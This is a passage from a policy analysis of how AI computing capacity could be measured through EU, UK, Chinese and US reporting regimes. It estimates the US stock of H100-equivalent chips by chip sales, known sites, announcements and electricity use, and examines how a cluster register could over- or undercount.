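Data on tenants' servers is a further gap, because more than half of the reporting sites are colocation data centres, which rent space, power and cooling to companies that bring their own servers. The owner knows how much electricity a tenant uses but often not what the servers are, and the contract may forbid passing on such details. The regulation required owners to collect the figures from their tenants. Uptime Institute calls this unworkable, and one operator considered sending tenants a general letter in the hope that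 nobody would answer.

BIS's draft rule was better designed in this respect because it put the reporting duty on the cluster's holder, who would normally know what the chips are. The EU puts that duty on the data centre's operator, who is easier to find but knows less about the chips.

### Who sees the EU data

The European Commission's *Energy performance of data centres* explains that the Commission publishes totals and averages on an online dashboard. It withholds figures for any country, type or size of data centre with fewer than three reports. Even the data supplied for the study contained no names or detailed locations. Three US sites had passed 10^20 OP/s in September 2024, which would have been just enough for BIS to publish a figure under the same rule.

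Operators remain worried despite confidentiality. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) reports that these concerns compromised the second round, which collected data for 2024. The Netherlands was the first member state to publish its data from that round and did so more openly than any other, which exposed persistent quality problems. Such openness can improve a register because outsiders find errors that officials miss, but it may also discourage operators from filing.

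The Commission proposed a partial compromise on 21 September 2026. From 15 August 2027, each reporting data centre would receive a public label that grades its energy and water use. The National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026) explains that other details of individual sites would stay confidential and that operators would no longer have to report data traffic. The European Parliament and the member states had two months to object.

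The PUE would be the useful item on the label for estimating compute, since outside analysts otherwise have to assume this measure of energy overhead. The top grade requires a PUE of 1.15 or less and the bottom grade covers anything above 1.9, so the published value could correct a large error at an unusual site, although the label wouldn't identify the chips.

### Britain's planned duty

The British government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025, according to Kennedys' *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)*. It would treat data centres as essential services, like electricity and water supply. The threshold is 1 MW of rated IT load, or 10 MW for an "enterprise" data centre, which a company runs only for itself. The bill would also cover foreign companies that provide services in the UK, according to Foot Anstey's *Cyber Security & Resilience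 Bill*.

Data centre operators would have to notify regulators about their operations, manage security risks and report serious incidents under the UK's cyber security bill, according to BTW Media's *UK cyber security bill makes data centres national security targets*. The technology ministry and Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise them jointly. The bill's purpose is to protect services from attack, so regulators need to know who runs a site and how many customers depend on it, but have no particular need to know whether it holds GPUs.

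The higher limit for enterprise sites makes sense for that purpose, because fewer outsiders suffer when a company's private data centre fails. It would be a mistake in a count of AI chips, because a developer could fill a private 9 MW site with about 10,800 H100e and stay outside the regime, while a cloud company with a tenth as much hardware would be close to its own, lower limit. Several such private sites could together hold as many chips as a reportable cluster without any of them being reported.

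The duty has not yet produced any data. The legislation was still a bill on 30 June 2026, according to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*. In *Regulating data centres* (2026), the law firm Gowling WLG expected the bill to become law later that year, but the duties to start only after further regulations and codes of practice. In *UK Cyber Security Bill* (2026), Baker McKenzie expected the whole regime to be in effect by 2028.

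By then, a list of every site above 1 MW would be a useful starting point, especially for the small sites that satellite analysts tend to miss. A regulator with the addresses could buy images of each site or ask a short supplementary question about chips. The EU's experience suggests that compiling the list would be harder than either of these steps.

### China's national totals

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publishes national totals of computing capacity in exaFLOPS (10^18 operations per second). These are closer to a compute stock than anything the EU collects, but they are ambiguous unless the ministry also specifies the numerical precision and the kinds of computer included.

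Official totals of computing capacity depend heavily on the numerical precision used to measure them. The outside estimate for Chinese companies at the end of 2025 is 1.16 million H100e. If that capacity consisted entirely of H100s, the official total would be about 2,300 exaFLOPS at 8 bits or 1,150 at 16 bits. At 32 bits, a common standard for ordinary servers, an H100 performs only 67 teraFLOPS without its specialised matrix circuits, so the total would be about 78 exaFLOPS, roughly a thirtieth of the 8-bit figure. A change of precision from one year to the next would look like sudden growth or collapse in capacity.

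A national figure also adds up many sites. That is appropriate for measuring a national stock, but the figure doesn't show whether any one site could train a large model, and outsiders can't check it site by site. The total may include ordinary servers, and it would leave out machines that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Installed capacity can also exceed the capacity in use. If 76% of racks are in use, as reported around Huawei's Horinger campus, a total based on the capacity of finished buildings would overstate the capacity in use by about a third. An official count of idle racks in each province, and of the chips in them, would help analysts tell whether a total covered all installed capacity or only the part in use.

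### US export rules

US export law already multiplies a chip's speed by its number of bits, which deals with much of the precision problem. The unit is called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × number of bits

A chip's TPP is its highest score at any precision, so the H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and Nvidia's Rubin 140,000. At 8 bits, 10^20 OP/s equals 800 million TPP. BIS could have stated its cluster threshold in TPP, which would have settled which precision owners should use.

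BIS did use TPP in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), which sorted countries into tiers and set how many AI chips each could receive. The Commerce Department has since withdrawn the framework, which would have produced three kinds of records relevant to compute stocks outside the United States.

Companies based in certain favoured countries could have received chips there without a licence. If the chips' owner was going to receive a cumulative 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the exporter would have had to get a certificate from the owner and send it to BIS before the first shipment. This threshold is less than a third of the 2023 order's, measured at 8 bits. It applied to everything an owner received under this licence exception, so owners could not have avoided it by splitting the chips between small sites, although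 that could have worked under the proposed rule on clusters.

The certificate was a poor measure of quantity, however. It described the type of goods and contained promises about their use, and each owner gave it only once. BIS would have learned that a company had reached 16,000 H100s, but not whether it went on to buy 200,000. Officials would have needed customs or sales records to count the later purchases.

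Manufacturers would have kept better figures. Another exception in the framework let exporters ship controlled chips to factories and warehouses abroad if they could account for the number of items entering and leaving each facility. They had to update these records at least every six months. The records could have shown how many chips were waiting to be built into servers. Estimates based on chip sales can't separate those chips from chips in use. But the rule required companies only to keep the records, not to file them, so BIS would have had to request them.

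The most detailed questions about clusters were about exports to Macau and a group of restricted countries that includes China. Under an exception for notified exports, a seller of certain less powerful chips had to notify BIS at least 25 days in advance. On the framework's version of the form, the seller had to state whether the chips would go into a cluster and, if so, give the finished cluster's total TPP and say whether one company would use it internally or others would have access, for example through a cloud service.

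Those answers would have covered capacity, ownership and, to some extent, use. But the notices would have been hard to add up, because each had to give the power of the whole cluster once complete. If three sellers supplied one cluster of 30 million TPP, BIS would have received three notices of 30 million, and adding them together would have given 90 million. Sellers also had to rely on what the buyer told them about the finished cluster, and the buyer might never complete it. The most powerful data-centre chips didn't qualify for the exception.

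The favoured-country certificates and the factory accounts belonged to exceptions that the framework created, so they lapsed when it was withdrawn. The exception for notified exports is older and did not depend on the framework, which only revised it. However, the cluster questions are in a paragraph that the framework rewrote, so they may have lapsed too.

Ordinary licensing doesn't depend on the framework either. Where US law requires a licence to export chips, the exporter has to tell BIS who will receive them and how many it wants to send. Exporters don't always ship everything they are allowed to, so the approved quantities are an upper limit on legal deliveries. These quantities leave out smuggled chips, chips made in China and machines that Chinese companies rent abroad.

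Export records could be used to estimate the American stock by subtraction. If BIS knew how many chips Nvidia and its competitors had sold and how many had gone abroad, the remainder would be in the United States. Errors in the amount abroad would affect the estimate only modestly, because most chips stay in the country. With 72% of 20.2 million H100e in the United States, a 10% error in the amount abroad would shift the American total by about 570,000 H100e, or 4%. Errors would matter far more for a small country, where one misrecorded shipment could be most of the stock.

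## The US stock measured four ways, with and without cluster reports

Based mainly on chip sales, an estimated 14 million H100e of AI computing capacity was running in the United States on 31 March 2026. The true figure was probably between 10 and 20 million. Known sites, announcements and electricity use give three more estimates for the same day. That is the latest date for which Epoch AI has published both a world total and how much of it is at known sites.

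In the table, the inputs are published figures unless marked "derived". The estimates and ranges are calculations from those inputs.

| Source | Inputs | US estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | 20.2 million H100e worldwide; US share of 60–63% up to 2024 and 72% in 2025 | 13.9 million | 10–20 million |
| Known sites | Epoch AI's site records of June 2026 | at least 4.5 million | 3–8.5 million |
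| Announcements | 850,000 H100e listed in March 2025; coverage of 10–20% | 19 million | 11–28 million |
| Electricity | 170 TWh at AI sites worldwide in 2025 (derived); US share of 45–72% | 19 million | 7–38 million |

### The arithmetic

Epoch AI's world total of 20.2 million H100e counts chips sold up to the end of 2025 and already allows three months to install them. Subtracting another three months of sales to estimate how many chips are running would deduct the same delay twice. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) gives 21.3 million for the end of 2025, 5% higher.

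At the usual growth of 3.3 times a year, about 6.1 million of the 20.2 million had been sold by the end of 2024 and 14.1 million in 2025. Applying the customs-based US share for each period gives

6.1 million × 61.5% + 14.1 million × 72% = 13.9 million H100e

or 69% of the world total. The better-known share of 72% includes the first half of 2026, when more of the new chips went to the United States, so it is slightly too high for this date. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) put almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters on American soil in May 2025. That is so close to the 75% on the list of announced clusters two months earlier that it may come from the same data.

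Most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges for chip sales span a factor of about two. For example, it puts Nvidia's A100 sales in early 2022 at 47,000 H100e, with a range of 36,000 to 60,000. Dividing and multiplying 13.9 million by 1.4 gives the range of 10 to 20 million, which also spans a factor of about two. This assumes that the errors for different chips all go in the same direction. That is pessimistic but not absurd, because the estimates for Nvidia's chips rely on similar guesses about prices.

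Smuggling adds a smaller error. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even if all of those chips had first entered the United States as legal imports, subtracting the median would lower the US estimate by only 5%.

The US sites in Epoch AI's June records total 4.5 million H100e on 31 March, and the foreign sites total 0.45 million. If every estimate were 1.5 times too high, the US total would be 3 million. Sites that Epoch AI found later raise the upper limit. The September edition, as copied by Globaia, lists 9.1 million H100e worldwide for 1 April, but its monthly series counts part of a building's capacity during construction. Subtracting the known foreign sites leaves at most about 8.5 million in the United States. The range of 3 million to 8.5 million covers only the sites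 Epoch AI has found, so the national stock can easily be larger.

For announcements, the calculation starts from the 850,000 H100e that Pilz and colleagues listed in the United States in March 2025. Dividing by 15%, the middle of their coverage range, and adding a year of growth gives

850,000 ÷ 0.15 × 3.3 = 18.7 million H100e

The low end of the range assumes 20% coverage and growth of 2.6 times a year, the slower rate that Epoch AI found more recently. The high end assumes 10% coverage and growth of 3.3 times a year.

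The electricity estimate needs the most assumptions. The International Energy Agency's growth rates imply that AI-focused sites used about 170 TWh worldwide in 2025. The United States used 45% of the electricity of all data centres and received 72% of new AI computing capacity, so its share of those 170 TWh was probably somewhere in between. A share of 59% gives 100 TWh. With an energy overhead (PUE) of 1.145 and average use of 70%, that takes

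100 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ÷ 1.145 ÷ 0.7 = 14.2 GW of IT power

on average in 2025. Nine more months at the 50% annual growth in AI sites' electricity use bring it to 19.3 GW by March 2026.

The calculation converts power into chips using Epoch AI's count from January 2026. Epoch AI found that 15 million H100e of chips would draw over 10 GW, and a whole site draws roughly twice as much as its chips. That is about 1.3 kW of facility power, or 1.03 kW of IT power, per H100e, so 19.3 GW could run about 19 million H100e. Varying every input within its plausible limits gives a range of 7 to 38 million.

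### Why the estimates differ

Known sites account for about a third of the estimate from chip sales. The rest may be chips in sites that Epoch AI had not found by June, chips in older data centres outside its search, or chips that took longer than three months to install. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses a lower threshold abroad but includes American sites only if they have roughly 100 MW or more of IT power at full size, so hundreds of smaller American sites could be absent.

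The announcement and electricity estimates are both about a third higher than the chip-sales estimate, but they are weak evidence that the chip-sales estimate is too low. The announcement estimate uses a growth factor of 3.3 taken from chip sales, so an error in the sales data would affect both of those estimates. The 10–20% coverage figure is rough, and at 20% the same calculation gives 14 million.

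The electricity estimate is closer to the sales estimate for March 2026 than for mid-2025, when the electricity method gives 9 to 14 million H100e and sales imply just over five million. The gap narrows only because the sales series more than triples in a year while the electricity series grows by half. If conventional servers explain the higher electricity estimate in 2025, their share of electricity use should fall as AI grows.

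Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the world's AI data-centre capacity at about 30 GW at the start of 2026. If the United States has 69% of that capacity and each H100e requires 1.3 kW of facility power, the US stock is about 15.5 million H100e. This is close to the sales estimate, but forecasters often calculate capacity totals from chip sales. If this total was calculated that way, it is not independent evidence for the sales estimate.

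Chip sales therefore deserve the most weight. Growth of 2.6 to 3.3 times a year would have brought the US stock to between 24 and 27 million H100e by the end of September 2026, assuming that 78% of new chips went to the US, as in the first half of the year. This projection doesn't depend on Rubin chips because, according to Epoch AI, Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter ending in July.

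### The share in clusters above 10^20 OP/s

The June records list 22 US sites that had at least 50,500 H100e, the order's threshold at 8-bit precision, on 31 March 2026. Together they held 4.25 million H100e. Thirteen of them were also above the 16-bit threshold of 101,000 H100e, and those thirteen held 3.58 million. If every owner of a cluster above the threshold had reported it correctly, and BIS had counted each cluster once, a register would have contained at least 31% of the estimated US stock with the 8-bit threshold and at least 26% with the 16-bit threshold.

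The full share depends on where the other 9.4 million H100e were. If a fraction f of them was in large clusters, the register's share at 8 bits is

share = (4.25 + 9.4 × f) ÷ 13.9

A quarter would raise it to 47% and half to 64%. Nobody knows f, but assumptions about how site sizes are distributed give a rough estimate. The next table divides the whole stock among sites ranging from 1,000 H100e to 690,000 H100e, the largest at the time. Site capacity doubles at each step, and the rows differ in the share of the stock at each step.

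| Spread of capacity | Share above threshold at 8 bits | At 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling of size holds the same total capacity | 40% | 29% |
| Each doubling holds 1.19 times as much as the one below | 60% | 47% |
| Each doubling holds 1.41 times as much | 76% | 64% |

For the first row, the share is ln(M ÷ T) ÷ ln(M ÷ m), where M is the largest site, T the threshold and m the smallest site. Lowering m from 1,000 to 100 H100e reduces the 8-bit share in that row from 40% to 30%. The same change reduces the share in the last row by only two percentage points, because small sites hold so little of the compute there.

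Later records are evidence against the first row. In early September 2026, known US sites above the 8-bit threshold held about 11 million H100e out of an estimated 23 million, or 48%. An even spread up to the largest site at that date would put only 44% in such sites, and Epoch AI had certainly not found all of them. A complete register would probably have covered between half and three-quarters of the stock at the 8-bit threshold, and perhaps ten percentage points less at the 16-bit threshold.

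The minimum share has risen steeply since 2023. The table's stocks for 2023 to 2025 are projected back from the March 2026 estimate, assuming growth of 3.3 times a year. The last row uses the later edition of the records, so part of its increase comes from newly discovered sites.

| Date | US stock (million H100e) | In known sites above threshold, 8 bits | At 16 bits | Minimum share, 8 bits | At 16 bits |
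|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 11 September 2024 | 2.0 | 0.18 | 0 | 9% | 0% |
| 20 January 2025 | 3.0 | 0.42 | 0 | 14% | 0% |
| 31 March 2026 | 13.9 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 31% | 26% |
| 4 September 2026 | 23 | 11 | 10 | 48% | 43% |

Cuofano's figure of 2.5 million H100e worldwide in early 2024 fits the backward calculation, which gives 2.5 million running three months later. The stock for October 2023 is less certain, since Epoch AI found that quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023. Whatever the total, no known site had reached the threshold.

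So when Biden signed the order, a register at this threshold would have been almost useless for measuring the national stock. By 2026, the same threshold would have worked fairly well, because companies concentrated their new chips in very large sites.

These shares are calculated by site, whereas the order applied to clusters. If every site consisted of two equal halves with no fast link between them, a site would need 101,000 H100e before either half reached the 8-bit threshold. The 8-bit share for March 2026 would then fall from 31% to 26%, the same as the 16-bit share. Splitting sites into many small clusters would lower the shares much further.

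### How a register could mislead

If the total is too high, double counting is the most likely cause. At Stargate Abilene in Texas, Crusoe developed the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. If all three reported the site's 1.02 million H100e as of late November 2026 and BIS added up the reports, it would count over three million.

The same problem would have affected much of the national total. Of the 4.25 million H100e in large sites in March 2026, about 1.65 million were in sites whose listed users did not include the owner. Another 0.86 million were in sites that the owner shared with other companies. If the owner filed one report for each of these sites and the tenants filed another, the total would rise by 39% to 59%.

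A cluster's legal owner can be yet another company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors or the data-centre developer jointly own some of xAI's data centres, often through a company set up for the purpose. It also notes that Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them on to its own customers. Each company in that chain could claim to possess the cluster, or assume that another had reported it.

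Comparing the total with chip sales would not have exposed the double counting, because even the inflated total of 6.8 million chips was below the 13.9 million running. Estimates of who owns the chips are a better check. Epoch AI assigns a rented chip only to the cloud company that owns it, so a register that listed OpenAI as the owner of a million chips would clearly conflict with those estimates. The simplest way to fix the double counting is to match the reported addresses.

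American companies' foreign branches would also have inflated a count of chips on US soil. Oracle's site in Batam, Indonesia, passed the 8-bit threshold in April 2026 with 84,000 H100e. If Oracle held it through a branch and BIS listed capacity only by company, the site would have counted as American. Batam's capacity equals less than 1% of the US stock, but Epoch AI says the largest American cloud companies fairly often build abroad. Customs records assign the chips to Indonesia, so they could reveal the error in the total, and satellite images could locate the building.

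Counting planned capacity as working capacity would have been a much larger error. The draft rule covered plans for six months ahead. According to Epoch AI's June records, about five million H100e of capacity opened, or was due to open, at large US sites between April and September 2026. An official who added that to the 4.25 million running at such sites on 31 March would have got over nine million. Dated satellite images are a good way to catch this mistake, because an unfinished roof or a missing row of chillers usually means a building isn't working yet.

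A quarterly register would also become outdated between filings. Notices filed on 15 April would describe clusters at the end of March, and officials would have nothing newer until 15 July. By then the stock would have grown 32% to 41%, so the register would show only 71% to 76% of it. The companies' plans could fill much of that gap if the planned clusters opened on time. Quarterly chip sales would show that the total had changed, but chip-makers publish them weeks after the quarter ends, and the chips then take time to install. Only electricity meters could show the change within days, if a utility or grid operator shared the readings.

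Some owners might not report at all, as happened in the first round of the EU register. With only 15 companies, BIS could follow up with each one, but a single refusal would leave a larger gap in the data. Google's eight large sites held 0.83 million H100e in March 2026, or 19% of the capacity above the 8-bit threshold. Satellite analysts would notice if a register left out a site they already knew, such as Papillion, but they would be unlikely to find a converted warehouse that nobody had written about. Sales records might reveal that the chips existed, because the seller has to send them to someone.

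False reports are harder to catch than missing ones if the lie is modest. Suppose an owner with 300,000 H100e reported 220,000. Epoch AI expects its estimate for an ordinary site to be within a factor of 1.5 only 80% of the time, so it could not tell whether the report was false. A report of 50,000 would be inconsistent with the site's cooling equipment if the site had the 255 MW of IT power that 300,000 H100e need at Colossus 2's efficiency. The owner could still claim that the halls were half empty or full of old chips. Meter readings could be used to check the first claim, and the seller's invoices to check the second.

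### Checking Colossus 2

Estimates for Colossus 2 in Memphis changed a great deal, even though it should be one of the easiest sites in the country to measure. It is among the largest, analysts have photographed it repeatedly, and Epoch AI says that its owner, SpaceXAI, disclosed the types and numbers of its chips.

| Date described | Source | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | SemiAnalysis, satellite images | 119 chillers; no substation or turbines visible on the site |
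| 8 September 2025 | Epoch AI | no working capacity |
| 19 October 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 H100e |
| 6 April 2026 | Epoch AI | 560,000 H100e |
| 1 July 2026 | Epoch AI, forecast made in June | 1.1 million H100e |
| 27 November 2026 | Epoch AI | 946 MW of IT power, 1.11 million H100e |
| 30 November 2026 | Epoch AI | 1,246 MW of IT power, 1.475 million H100e |
| 2027 | Epoch AI, planned | 1,531 MW of IT power |

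The figures up to 27 November rise in multiples of about 278,000 H100e, equivalent to about 110,000 Blackwell chips at 8 bits. Epoch AI therefore appears to add the site's hardware in standard blocks, though the chips are unlikely to have started running in such even steps. For sites that set records, Epoch AI expects its computing estimate to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value, and its opening date to be within three months, 80% of the time. The range around the 27 November figure was therefore 0.86 to 1.45 million H100e, and the figure published three days later was just outside it.

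Epoch AI usually calculates the power estimate from the chip estimate or vice versa, so comparing the two can't settle this. Both rose by about a third at the end of November.

Permits give an upper limit on what the owner may build, but they proved unreliable in Memphis, where aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1 and the company's permit application listed 15. A generator permit also does not show the number or type of chips.

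Under the draft rule, Colossus 2 should have appeared in the notice due on 15 July 2025, because it started up by October. BIS would have known about it a month before SemiAnalysis counted the chillers. Later notices could have given the number of working chips at the end of each quarter, so the one due on 15 October 2026 would have shown whether the extra 300 MW was already running in September.

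A chip count by model, if SpaceXAI answered honestly, would have ended the argument, but a single figure in OP/s would not have. The 27 November figure implies about 440,000 Blackwell chips, which perform 1.1 × 10^21 OP/s at 16 bits, 2.2 × 10^21 at 8 bits and 4.4 × 10^21 at 4 bits. SpaceXAI could have reported any of the three, and the 4-bit figure would have made an unchanged site look four times as large as the 16-bit figure.

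### What only the owners know

Knowing the exact chip types would improve the estimate for a single site much more than the estimate of the national total. An ordinary site that Epoch AI estimates at 200,000 H100e could plausibly have anything from 133,000 to 300,000. Independent errors mostly cancel in the sum of the 22 large sites of March 2026, which should be within about 11% of the truth four times out of five. The total is less reliable if the errors have a common cause, for example if Google has been installing its newest TPUs earlier than analysts assume. Owners' reports would remove that risk, but they would not cover chips in clusters too small to report.

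Outsiders can see almost nothing of how servers are networked. Epoch AI points out that a company might not use a data centre as one training cluster even if all its servers are connected. Several campuses can also work as one cluster, which is uncommon but has already been demonstrated below frontier scale. An official needs this information to judge which company could train the largest model, but it hardly affects a national total.

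Outsiders know the tenants of many large sites but seldom how much each one uses. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor as users of Colossus 2 but doesn't give each one's share of the chips. SpaceXAI knows the shares from its contracts, but neither the order nor the draft rule included a question about them, so BIS would have had to add one.

The case for having owners report their plans is weaker than it looks, because public forecasts already extend much further than six months. Epoch AI tracks construction through 2028, and some of its forecasts have been accurate. In June 2026 it expected Stargate Abilene to reach 1.0 million H100e on 1 November, and in late November it estimated that the site had 1.02 million. It was less accurate about Meta's Prometheus, which it expected to reach 1.0 million in October. On 27 November Prometheus was not among the five largest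 sites Epoch tracked, the smallest of which had 637,000. Owners would have known earlier about any delay, and also about new chips going into finished buildings, which images of a construction site can't show.

Anyone can use and correct the public estimates, which is a large advantage. Even government economists use them. Federal Reserve staff charted planned clusters with Epoch AI's data and included small projects with no opening date in the total for 2030. The register would not have helped with those projects because they were below 10^20 OP/s at 16 bits. For larger clusters, it would have given BIS better figures than anyone outside has, but the confidentiality clause would have kept those figures inside BIS.

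BIS could have improved the public estimates by publishing a single total, without identifying any site. If it had announced, for example, that clusters above the threshold held 14 million H100e in September 2026, analysts who knew of 11 million would have learned that they were missing about three million in large clusters, and that the rest of the gap between their count and chip sales was in smaller clusters or in chips not yet running.
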